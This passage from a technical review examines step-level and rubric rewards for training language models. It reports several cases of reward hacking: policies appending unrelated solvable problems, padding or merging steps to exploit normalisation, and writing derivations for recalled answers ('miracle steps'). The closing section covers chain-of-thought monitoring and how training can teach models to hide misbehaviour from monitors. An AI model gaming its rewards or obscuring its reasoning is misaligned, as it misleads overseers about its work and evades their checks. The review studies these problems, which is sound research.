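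The simplest reward was y alone. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it answered a question about a walk to a coffee shop incorrectly, appended a problem that involved multiplying a matrix by a number, and received a reward of 1 for solving it. Training rewards reached their maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The fix was to multiply y by a format check, which is 1 only if the response has exactly one answer section, one boxed answer and no text after the answer.

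A second formula added the share of steps that the judge accepted. For k accepted steps out of n, the reward was

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid format}]\left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y\right)$$

This encouraged the policy to split its work into trivial steps. With one wrong step in five, k/n is 0.8, and splitting the four correct steps into nine raises it to 0.9. The reward rises by only 0.04, but if all the rollouts in a group have the same verdict, GRPO's normalisation can turn that difference into a full-sized advantage. In an example from training, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early on and in 39 steps later. The format check was in use but did not prevent this.

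Selective Advantage, a formula that does not use k/n, led to the same behaviour. It removes the positive advantage from wrong steps in accepted solutions and the negative advantage from correct steps in rejected ones. But the judge missed more errors in long solutions, so wrong steps in long accepted solutions often kept their positive advantage.

The opposite exploit, packing everything into one step, came from a formula that divides each step's verdict, +1 or −1, by the number of steps K. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step receives a reward of 1, while each step of a longer solution receives less. That is only part of the explanation, because the rewards for K correct steps still add up to 1. Before adding up the rewards, the formula also subtracts their mean over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. For example, if one correct solution has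 a single step with reward 1 and another has four steps with reward 0.25 each, the mean over the five steps is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The single step then gets +2 and each of the four gets −0.5, so the total from the first step of the longer solution onward is −2. Subtracting an average from every step penalises the number of steps, as in PURE's one-step failure.

Rahman and colleagues associate the last two exploits with versions that lack step penalties, but give no formula for the penalty. Selective Advantage had the highest average on three benchmarks, 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the format-checked verdict alone and about 38% for an outcome reward based on known answers. Their main result, which uses only the verdict on the whole solution, was 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the outcome reward. So the judge's reading of the steps seems useful even when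 the steps have no rewards of their own.

### Potential-based shaping

There is one kind of step reward that provably doesn't change which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this holds for an extra reward of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it. For a language model, the state is the problem and the text so far. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that this form is necessary. Unless one knows more about the task, any other extra reward can make a worse policy optimal.

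Suppose γ is 1, and cancelling x − 3 raises the potential from 0.7 to 0.9. If the policy then multiplies by x − 3, the potential returns to 0.7. A policy that repeats these two steps gains 0.2 and loses 0.2 each round. If developers rewarded the increases but did not penalise the decreases, the policy would earn another 0.2 every round.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that when rollouts end, all final states must also have zero potential. Otherwise, the extra rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), and the policy can gain by ending with text that scores well. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for reasoning quality as the potential, and the extra reward for a response reduces to the score of the finished text. The 1999 result doesn't guarantee that this bonus leaves the best policy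 unchanged.

A judge's rubric score doesn't automatically meet the conditions either. The judge rates the step itself, so a step can earn credit each time the policy repeats it, and that credit is never subtracted at the end. Counting each criterion only once prevents repeated credit, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time bonuses can still change which solutions are preferred. Normalisation can also disrupt a reward that resembles potential-based shaping, as in the Dark Room collapse.

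One could turn a rubric into a potential by letting Φ be the share of criteria met so far and setting it to zero at the end, but this would defeat much of the rubric's purpose. An outcome reward gives term-by-term division the same score as valid cancelling, and exact shaping would leave the two equally good. It could speed up learning but couldn't make sound reasoning preferable to a lucky error. A rubric meant to do that has to change which policy is best, so it can't have the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

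Developers who only want faster learning can remove the step reward before training ends. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a fixed weight on its process reward. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened this problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained on the outcome reward alone.

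### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use the idea of a potential to choose what a step reward should measure. They reward a step for the change it makes in the chance of success, but measure that chance with a separate model called the prover. If Q^μ is the prover's chance of finishing correctly, the reward for step t is

$$A^{\mu}_t = Q^{\mu}(\text{after step } t) - Q^{\mu}(\text{before step } t)$$

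Training adds α times this reward to the policy's own chance of success after the step. Because it doesn't add up future progress, which potential-based shaping does, the total doesn't cancel and the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply.

The prover has to differ from the policy because training on outcomes already reinforces steps that raise the policy's own chance of success. It also shouldn't be too strong. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance from 0.1 to 0.3. A prover that makes four attempts with the policy and succeeds if any is correct has a chance of 0.34 before the step and 0.76 after it, so the progress is 0.42. With 32 attempts, the chances are 0.97 and almost 1, so the progress is only 0.03. Setlur and colleagues found that rewarding a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, produced policies that only rephrased the question.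 A strong prover can still solve the problem after the rephrasing, so the step earns a high reward without making progress.

They trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as outcome rewards. The smaller model was the best prover for both policies, even though both soon outperformed it.

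Later work gives more reason for caution. Gao and colleagues gained less than a point from their bounded step rewards, although they didn't use a separate prover to measure them. *TACO* (2026) rewards the change in correctness across an agent's tool use. The paper explains that its estimate is only approximate and that it applies the reward under GRPO's normalisation, so the 1999 theorem supports the form of the reward but doesn't guarantee the result. Progress is also a poor measure of whether a step is sound, so training for valid reasoning requires a separate criterion. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, a PRM trained with a progress term was no better than guessing at finding faulty steps. Setlur and colleagues accept this trade-off, arguing that a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer.

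### What several criteria change

The experiments above use one score or verdict per step, so none of them tests what the formulas imply for several criteria.

The first option is to take a minimum over both steps and criteria, so that a solution scores 1 only if every step meets every criterion. This is stricter than a minimum over one overall score, because progress or economy can't compensate for an invalid rule. But as with a long list of errors, one mistaken verdict is enough to fail a sound solution. If the judge wrongly fails a met criterion 2% of the time, independently of its other verdicts, then 13% of flawless seven-step solutions get a 0 with one criterion, and 43% do with four. If the policy packs the same work into one step, the share with four criteria falls to 8%, so taking the minimum also encourages the one-step exploit.

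Averaging the four criteria within each step before taking the minimum would mean that one mistaken verdict lowers the score to 0.75 instead of 0. However, a step that uses an invalid rule but meets the other three criteria would also get 0.75. Alternatively, a second judge could recheck only the failures. If its mistakes were independent of the first judge's and equally rare, about 1% of flawless solutions would still fail. But more real faults would be missed, since two judges that each catch 80% of them would both catch only 64%.

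A sum over criteria has the opposite weakness. Restating x + 3 = 8 is valid and agrees with the earlier steps, but the solution doesn't need it and it doesn't improve the chance of success. Each restatement earns 1 point if validity is the only criterion, and 2 points if all four criteria are worth 1 point each. Adding a criterion for necessity doesn't remove the incentive to restate if failing it earns 0 points. An unnecessary step would have to lose at least as many points as it gains on the other criteria.

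The criteria may therefore need different rules. Taking the minimum step score suits validity, because one invalid step makes a derivation unsound. For progress, it suits to reward the change each step makes, so that undoing a step cancels its reward. Economy is easier to judge over the whole solution, where splitting or merging steps makes no difference. A gate like LongTraceRL's would give padded wrong solutions no reward, but if step rewards are summed, adding steps could still raise a correct solution's reward.

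## Step criteria for medical reasoning and search agents

Written mathematics has no natural step boundaries, which allowed one of SRaR's policies to put a whole solution under a single heading. Steps are clearer for an agent that uses a search engine, because each consists of one action, such as a search or the final answer, and the reasoning that led to it. But a criterion for good search queries doesn't apply to the final answer, and a query that makes sense at the start is unnecessary once the agent has found what it needs.

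Suppose an agent has to choose a treatment for a 12-year-old with leprosy and four numb patches of skin. It searches for how doctors classify the disease, finds a passage that recommends a third drug only for patients with six or more patches, and chooses the two-drug treatment. A judge can't fault the first step for citing no evidence, because the agent hasn't found any yet. By the last step, the agent has seen the passage, and only for that reason could a judge fault it for ignoring the passage if it had chosen differently.

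### FaithMed's criteria

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical questions with the help of searches. Their criteria follow five stages of evidence-based medicine, with three yes-or-no criteria for each. Which criteria the judge applies depends on the model's action and the evidence already available.

| Dimension | What the criteria require | Steps judged |
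|---|---|---|
| Ask | State the clinical question, identify the patient's decisive features, and narrow the problem down | First step |
| Acquire | Search for a real gap in knowledge, build on earlier results, and keep decisive details in the query | Searches |
| Appraise | Report passages accurately, point out conflicts between them, and say when they are insufficient | Any step after a search has returned results |
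| Apply | Check that the evidence fits the patient, use it to rule out alternatives, and give priority to the best source | Any step after a search has returned results |
| Assess | Express uncertainty, test an early hypothesis, and name a trade-off | Final answer |

An opening search is therefore judged on Ask and Acquire, while an answer based on search results is judged on Appraise, Apply and Assess. *HaPRL* (2026), a method for agents that search within images, keeps the same five dimensions for every question but changes their weights. Evidence counts for 0.30 of the score in a general search and 0.40 when the agent has to read text in the image.

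FaithMed began with 26 criteria. To prune them, Zhang, Sun and colleagues had a judge apply them to 300 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. A language model merged two criteria if the correlation between their verdicts was above 0.70 or below -0.70, and rewrote any criterion that was inapplicable in more than 80% of cases. The procedure also removed criteria that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of solutions met. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits.

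These thresholds depend on how DeepSeek-R1 behaves. It meets 46% of the Apply criteria, while the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model meets 21%. A criterion that DeepSeek-R1 almost always meets could still be informative for the weaker model, but the procedure would remove it.

Some of the remaining criteria also reward the agent more for writing particular sentences than for good judgement. To pass the early-hypothesis test, the agent has to name a tempting diagnosis and then reject it, so an agent that immediately recognises the right diagnosis fails.

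### Comparing steps taken in similar situations

FaithMed uses an idea from GiGPO, a method introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), instead of comparing steps by number as SRaR does. When several rollouts reach the same state, such as the same page of an online shop, GiGPO compares the actions they take there. In one example, it ranks opening the first item on the page above opening the second, and both above going to the next page.

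Medical searches rarely return exactly the same text, so FaithMed accepts close matches. All the first steps for a question form one group, because those agents have seen only the question. Later steps belong together if their latest search results have a text similarity of at least 0.8. If J is the judge's verdict (1 or 0) on criterion m for step k of rollout i, the step's reward is

$$r_{i,k} = \sum_{m}\left(J_{i,k,m}-\mu_{i,k,m}\right)$$

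The sum covers the criteria that apply to the step, and μ is the average verdict on criterion m among the steps in the group to which it applies. FaithMed then normalises these rewards within the group and adds them to the advantage from the final answer:

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{O} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}(G)}{\mathrm{std}(G)}$$

Here G is the set of rewards in the step's group, and λ is 0.05. The formula omits a small constant in the denominator. The paper describes r as a sum in one place and a mean in another. This makes little difference, because steps in the same group nearly always have the same number of criteria, so the sum and the mean differ by a constant factor, which normalisation removes.

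Subtracting μ matters because some criteria are much harder than others. Even after training, the smaller model meets 50% of the Acquire criteria but only 18% of the Assess criteria. Without the subtraction, searching again would usually score higher than answering. Suppose four steps follow the same search results and do equally well on Appraise and Apply:

| Step | Acquire or Assess criteria met | Process advantage without subtracting μ | Process advantage in FaithMed |
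|---|---|---|---|
| Better search | 2 of 3 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Weaker search | 1 of 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Better answer | 1 of 3 | 0 | +1 |
| Weaker answer | 0 of 3 | −1.41 | −1 |

FaithMed compares the two searches with each other and the two answers with each other. It doesn't use the rubric to decide whether the agent should have searched again or answered, so the agent can learn that choice only from the outcome reward.

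The small λ also keeps the final answer dominant. With eight rollouts, as in FaithMed, a right answer has an outcome advantage of at least 0.38 if any other answer is wrong. For a first step, the process term can add or subtract at most 0.13, so it can't reverse the sign. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, only the process term remains. It stays small because FaithMed multiplies by λ after normalising, so λ doesn't cancel.

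The model can learn from a step through this comparison only if other steps share its situation. If just one rollout retrieves a certain set of passages, its next step is alone in its group and gets a process advantage of zero, however good or bad it is. This mostly affects Appraise, Apply and Assess, since they rarely concern the first step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, object that identical states are rare in open-ended language tasks. Their method, iStar, normalises over every step of every rollout for the same task, so every step has others to be compared with, but an opening search may be compared with a final answer.

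In WebShop, a simulated online shop, iStar succeeded in 86.5% of tasks, GiGPO in 84.1% and GRPO in 80.1%. The difference between iStar and GiGPO is smaller than the variation between GiGPO's training runs. The two methods also reward steps differently, so the result is weak evidence about which comparison is better.

Another weakness of FaithMed is that it matches only the latest search results, so it can match two agents that have just read the same passage even if only one of them had already found the decisive fact. *EG-GRPO* instead groups search steps by all the facts the agent has found so far. When exact matches are scarce, it relaxes the matching rule in stages. It also rewards each fact only the first time it appears, so repeating a successful search brings no further reward.

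### What step rewards added in FaithMed

Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over seven medical benchmarks. They compared step rewards with a single process reward for the whole rollout (which they call an episode). They repeated the experiment with models first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions.

| Reward in training | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, after imitation | 4B, after imitation |
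|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Outcome only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Outcome and whole-episode process | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Outcome and step-level process | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Adding the whole-episode reward to the outcome reward improved results by at most half a point, while adding step rewards improved them by 6.8 and 4.7 points. Another variant compared steps within groups but gave each step the rubric score of its whole episode, which helped only a little. Under this scoring, an early search gets credit or blame for how the agent later handles the evidence. Comparing similar steps is therefore not enough if their scores depend on other steps.

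The gain over the outcome reward is much smaller after imitation, at 1.1 and 2.1 points. Without imitation, more than half of the 4-billion-parameter model's average gain comes from MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Imitation alone reached 57.8% on the same test. The smaller model's gains are more even, and it improved on all seven benchmarks.

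The trained models also follow the rubric more closely. The larger model's average score across the five dimensions was 35.1% before training, 42.2% after training with the whole-episode reward and 50.7% after training with step rewards. But training rewarded these same criteria, and the final scores match those from the judge used in training. A second judge gave nearly the same average, although the two agreed on only 80% of individual verdicts. The similar averages make it less likely that the policy merely learned one judge's quirks, but they don't show that meeting the criteria makes the reasoning sound.

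### Checking steps with fixed rules

Using a separate judge for every step takes more compute and makes training depend on the judge's calibration, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out about several search agents. FaithMed limits the extra compute by judging all of a step's criteria in one call. Some professions already divide a decision into fixed questions, and a program can replace the judge in those cases.

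Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, call this approach Verifiable Process Reward Models (VPRMs). They applied it to risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers decide how far flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. To assess randomisation, for example, the model has to answer four questions:

1. Does the report describe how patients were assigned to groups?
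2. Was the method random?
3. Could anyone have predicted the sequence?
4. Is an imbalance between the groups at the start likely?

A fixed rule turns the answers into a rating. The risk is moderate if the report doesn't describe the method and high if the method was not random. If the method was random, the risk is moderate if the sequence was predictable, high if an imbalance is likely, and low otherwise.

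For each step, a program checks whether the model addressed the right question and chose the right label. If sⁿ and sˡ are the scores for these two checks and wⁿ and wˡ their weights, the total reward is

$$R = \sum_t\left(w_t^{n}s_t^{n}+w_t^{l}s_t^{l}\right)+r_{\text{label}}$$

where r_label rewards the correct final rating. The checks are separate for each step, but the reward is a single number for the whole response, so training can still reinforce a wrong label if the rest is good enough.

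Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on assessments from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. In the table, F1 is averaged over the three risk levels so that common ratings don't dominate the score.

| Reward | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 81.5% | 70.2 |
| Outcome, and steps scored by a general language model | 78.2% | 56.1 |
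| Outcome, and steps scored by a medical PRM | 76.8% | 53.4 |
| Outcome, and order of questions checked by rule | 83.1% | 71.8 |
| Outcome, and order and labels checked by rule | 87.9% | 76.7 |
| Order and labels checked by rule, no outcome | 40.2% | 35.3 |

Training with either learned judge produced a worse model than training with the outcome reward alone, although the paper's text describes both judges as an improvement. Most of the benefit of the rules comes from checking the labels. The training data draws on the same collection as this test set, so two other test sets may be a better guide to performance on new reviews. On those two sets, VPRM raised accuracy by 2.1 and 3.9 points over the outcome reward.

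The method comes with a proof that, with large enough groups, responses with correct reasoning have a positive advantage on average and the others a negative one. But the proof assumes that correct reasoning already earns a higher average reward, and the result follows from that assumption by normalisation alone.

The rules can check whether the model's questions were the right ones in the right order, and whether its rating follows from its labels. Judging whether a trial's randomisation was predictable requires reading the trial report, so the program needs a reference label for that. Llama 3.1 405B, a general language model, generated these labels after being given the correct final rating. Two master's students checked 20 examples and judged 96.7% of the labels correct, but a larger sample could reveal more errors.

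The program also doesn't check the explanation that accompanies each label, so a model can call a sequence unpredictable for a false reason and still earn full reward. Because the rules are fixed, the model can't gain reward through confident prose that could sway a judge, but it can still be rewarded for a label that is correct by luck.

### Rewarding a step for what it makes possible

Rules can also score steps that follow no fixed list of questions. In *Every Step Counts*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by querying a database. An intermediate query scores 0 if it fails or repeats an earlier one. Otherwise it scores 1 plus the share of the correct result's cells that it returns. This gate applies to each step separately, so a failed query loses its own process reward without affecting the other steps.

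A query that only looks up how a table stores dates may return none of the needed cells, even if the next query depends on it. The method, FineStep, therefore gives each intermediate step half of its own score and half of the next step's value:

$$V_t = 0.5\,r_t + 0.5\,V_{t+1}$$

If the date query scores 1 and the final query, which comes right after it, scores 2, the date query's value is 1.5. Unlike a sum of step rewards, this weighted average can't exceed 2, so the policy can't accumulate value by adding queries.

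FineStep normalises the process and outcome values separately and averages them for every step except the final answer, which gets only the normalised outcome value. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this gave 68.5% accuracy on BIRD, a database benchmark, compared with 67.4% when intermediate steps used only the process value and 66.0% when they used only the outcome value. The process value benefits here from being computed using the correct result. It also has a loophole, since a query can include every needed cell by returning the whole table.

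### ARBOR's reusable criteria

FaithMed's rubric stays fixed while the policy changes. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead maintains a small store of criteria during training and uses it for many questions. It trains search agents on questions that require several connected facts. The method is mainly meant to learn from groups whose rollouts all have the same reward, which made up 41% to 48% of the groups in its training runs.

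To create new criteria, a language model takes a group of rollouts whose answers differ in quality. It compares the best rollout with the worst and with the second best, then drafts one to three criteria about how the agent searched. Each draft's scores on that group must vary enough between rollouts and must not be negatively correlated with answer quality.

Once there are eight drafts, the language model looks for common patterns and writes one or two general criteria that the store doesn't already cover. In one case, three drafts about different questions became a criterion that checks whether the agent identifies the right person or thing before searching for its attributes. ARBOR later used it to score 101 groups. The store holds at most six criteria. ARBOR removes a criterion if it repeatedly fails to separate rollouts or if its scores become negatively correlated with answer quality.

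Selecting criteria this way favours search habits that accompany correct answers. It could reject a criterion for careful use of evidence if careless agents answered correctly just as often.

ARBOR applies two criteria at a time. One is always the criterion most strongly correlated with answer quality, and the other rotates among the next best so that ARBOR keeps gathering evidence about them. A judge compares pairs of rollouts on each criterion, and a rollout gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. ARBOR ranks the eight rollouts by their original reward and compares only neighbours and some distant pairs, which takes fewer calls than the 28 per criterion needed to compare every pair.

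The average result becomes the rollout's process score. ARBOR subtracts the group's mean from this score, divides the difference by four if it is negative, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the original reward. Each score covers a whole rollout, so ARBOR, unlike FaithMed, doesn't identify which searches were good or bad.

If all the original rewards in a group are equal, normalisation cancels the factor of 0.1, as in Wang's experiment with household agents. Suppose four wrong rollouts have centred process scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. After ARBOR shrinks the negative scores, the normalised advantages are +1.55, +0.17, −0.69 and −1.04, and changing the factor of 0.1 would not alter them. In this example, the best failed search is reinforced about as strongly as a correct answer might be.

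This did not ruin training, perhaps because ARBOR's criteria have to be compatible with good answers, while Wang's agents could improve their predictions by doing nothing useful. But ARBOR's training lasted only 60 steps, and two of Wang's three models took longer than that to collapse.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the process scores reduced the share of groups whose answers all received the same reward, from 40.7% to 23.4%. The effect was largest in groups where every answer was wrong. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks with 725 questions in total.

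| Training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward | 55.6% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| DAPO, which discards groups without differences | 56.1% | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| Fixed rubric for each question, as in RaR | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.7% |
| ARBOR's drafts, used once and discarded | 58.6% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| ARBOR | 59.6% | 61.1% | 62.8% |

The same language model wrote the criteria, judged the rollouts and graded these answers. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues had a different model grade them, ARBOR's lead over GRPO was almost unchanged, at 3.6, 4.0 and 1.9 points.

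Keeping the criteria added 1.0 to 2.7 points over discarding them. Part of this gain may come from scoring more groups. ARBOR can't draft criteria when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, so without a store it has nothing to apply to those groups. The rubrics written for individual questions could score every group and still did worse, which suggests that coverage alone isn't enough.

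Waiting for 32 drafts instead of eight before updating lowered accuracy, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute to criteria that describe the policy's past behaviour. The weight on the process score mattered less, and all four values they tried beat GRPO.

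## Whether supervised steps make reasoning more faithful

Step rewards taught FaithMed's agents to meet more of their criteria, but a judge sees only what a model writes, which may not be how the model found its answer. Written reasoning can have three separate properties:

- It is valid if each step is correct.
- It supports the answer if the answer follows once a reader accepts the steps.
- It is faithful if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

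*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines faithfulness in this way and separates it from correctness, because a model can write a valid derivation that it didn't use to reach its answer, or accurately report flawed reasoning. The table shows four ways a model could arrive at x = 5 for (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8.

| What the model does | Valid | Supports the answer | Faithful |
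|---|---|---|---|
| Factors, cancels, solves and uses the result | yes | yes | yes |
| Recalls 5, then writes the same derivation | yes | yes | no |
| Divides term by term and uses the result | no | yes | yes |
| Works out x = 11 by mistake, then writes the recalled 5 | no | no | no |

The first two solutions contain the same text, so no rubric applied to the text can distinguish them. Papers on rubric rewards often use "faithful" to mean the other two properties. The Faithful Reasoning Rate in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* counts correct answers reached without a wrong step, and Jia and colleagues tested whether the stated answer matches the reasoning.

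Researchers have to intervene in the reasoning or look inside the model to test faithfulness. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and measures their effect on what follows. If someone changes x + 3 = 8 to x + 3 = 9 and the model answers 6, it was using that line. If it still answers 5, it either ignored the line or noticed the error. The results depend on the difficulty of the task.

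*Drop the Act* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when the model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Filtering rollouts with these probes during training reduced this behaviour by 11% to 100% across four kinds of task.

Outcome rewards don't reliably produce reasoning that is sufficient to reach the answer or that influences it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures both properties. Training on outcomes alone could raise accuracy without improving either, while adding rewards for both improved them.

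### Right answers from miracle steps

The strongest evidence that process rewards help concerns validity and support. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how models reach right answers through bad reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaws, and four annotators with advanced mathematical training then checked the solutions and classified the flaws they found.

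| Flaw | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests three values of n and claims a rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Solves a wrong equation, gets −827, then writes the correct 73 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
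| Irrelevant error | Gets −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

The term-by-term division would count as a numerical coincidence. In a miracle step, by contrast, the correct result doesn't follow from the preceding text even by a bad rule, which suggests that it came from somewhere else.

To find out where, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one 6% of the time. The right answer was among the model's 64 for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other flaws.

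Mang and colleagues consider memorised answers from earlier training a likely cause, but they describe the link as a correlation. If the comparison covers only the 21 miracle steps in the table, the 20-point gap amounts to about four cases. Even when an answer is among the top 64, the model may have worked out part of it internally rather than recalled it while writing its solution.

Stronger models made such errors too. On 32 problems chosen because all of the small model's solutions with right answers were flawed, annotators found flaws in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Some of o4-mini's flaws may only be omissions, because its solutions were so brief that annotators had trouble checking them.

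### The Rubric Reward Model

Mang and colleagues then trained a Rubric Reward Model (RRM) to penalise these flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem, guided by an example that gives one point for stating a strategy, six for calculating and checking the necessary properties, and three for linking them to the conclusion. The rubric must accept any valid method, unlike RGR-GRPO's factual criteria.

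Gemini scored sample solutions against these rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to predict the scores, using the same kind of reward as DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier. The resulting model, the RRM, reads a problem, its rubric and a solution, writes an analysis, and scores the solution from 0 to 10. The policy's reward is this score divided by ten. Because the score covers the whole solution, a flaw in one step lowers the reward for every step, as in RaR.

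The RRM was better than the alternatives at detecting flawed solutions that reached the right answer. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a general model given the list of six flaws and 0.38 for a PRM. But 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed, so a policy can earn the maximum reward with unsound reasoning.

Two copies of the same model were then trained on about 9,000 problems, one with the outcome reward and the other with the RRM. The main measure was Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 solutions has both a right answer and reasoning that passes a check by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the outcome reward scored 26.7% and the model trained with the RRM scored 62.6%.

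Much of this gain comes from finding more right answers. If only answers counted, the figure would have risen from 57.9% to 83.9%, a gain of 26 points instead of 36. The reasoning also improved. Among problems with at least one right answer, the share that also had a verified solution rose from 46% to 75%.

A measure that requires only one good solution in 1,024 is a poor guide to the typical solution. Human annotators checked a smaller sample with four solutions per problem. Among solutions that reached the right answer, they found flaws in 38% of those from the outcome-trained model (152 of 403) and 33% of those from the RRM-trained model (153 of 457). This improvement is much smaller than the main result suggests.

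In the same sample, Gemini accepted 3% of the solutions that the annotators considered flawed and rejected 17% of the sound ones. A 3% error rate matters with 1,024 attempts. If a problem has 50 flawed solutions with right answers and the errors are independent, Gemini will accept at least one of them 78% of the time. However, eight of the nine flawed solutions it accepted came from the outcome-trained model, so these errors probably don't explain the RRM's lead.

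Training with the RRM also reduced miracle steps by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected conditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to more detailed solutions. But they excluded every solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score from these counts, reasoning that the rubric reward couldn't correct flaws in those solutions. Training pushes solutions towards perfect scores, so some of the decline may come from flawed solutions dropping out of the counts.

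It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the rubrics. The RRM learned from Gemini's judgements, while the outcome-trained model did not. A version in which Gemini scored solutions without a rubric would separate the effect of the rubrics from that of Gemini's judgements, but Mang and colleagues considered it too expensive.

The RRM gives the same reward whether the policy has stopped relying on recalled answers or has learned to write proper derivations for answers it still recalls. Even a real decline in miracle steps could therefore have either explanation.

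### Reasoning as evidence for a monitor

The second possibility matters because developers check models' reasoning, or chain of thought, for misbehaviour, usually by having another model read it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The reasoning has to contain the relevant information in a form the monitor understands, but it doesn't have to be completely faithful. For example, if a model omits 2 × 2 = 4 from a long multiplication, its reasoning is incomplete, but any competent reader can still follow it.

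*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why reasoning can be informative. On hard tasks, current models need the written text as working memory, because they can carry out only a limited number of consecutive operations before producing each token. On easier tasks, they often write out their reasoning anyway. An outcome reward gives the model no direct incentive to make this text look good.

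Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warn that process supervision, including rewards for valid steps, could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. But they add that it might also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate. They think a small loss of monitorability could be worth accepting if the supervision greatly improved a model's behaviour.

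A 2025 OpenAI study found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can produce reasoning that hides misbehaviour from the monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully prevent this. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well.

Developers have mostly responded with caution. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises against training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal, or for purposes other than better outputs and actions. A step reward that improves accuracy could be compatible with this advice. A reward that only makes derivations more rigorous is harder to reconcile with it, unless the derivation is itself the output. According to Guan and colleagues,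 OpenAI's policy is to avoid strong direct pressure on the chain of thought.

### What developers measured in 2026

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally put some direct pressure on its models' reasoning, because the models grading rollouts had seen that reasoning during parts of training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the incident. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the grader's rewards, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

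Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect. The scores could still miss the loss of something rare, such as an occasional mention of a misaligned goal, and a weak pressure could add up over a very long training run. A similar accident at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

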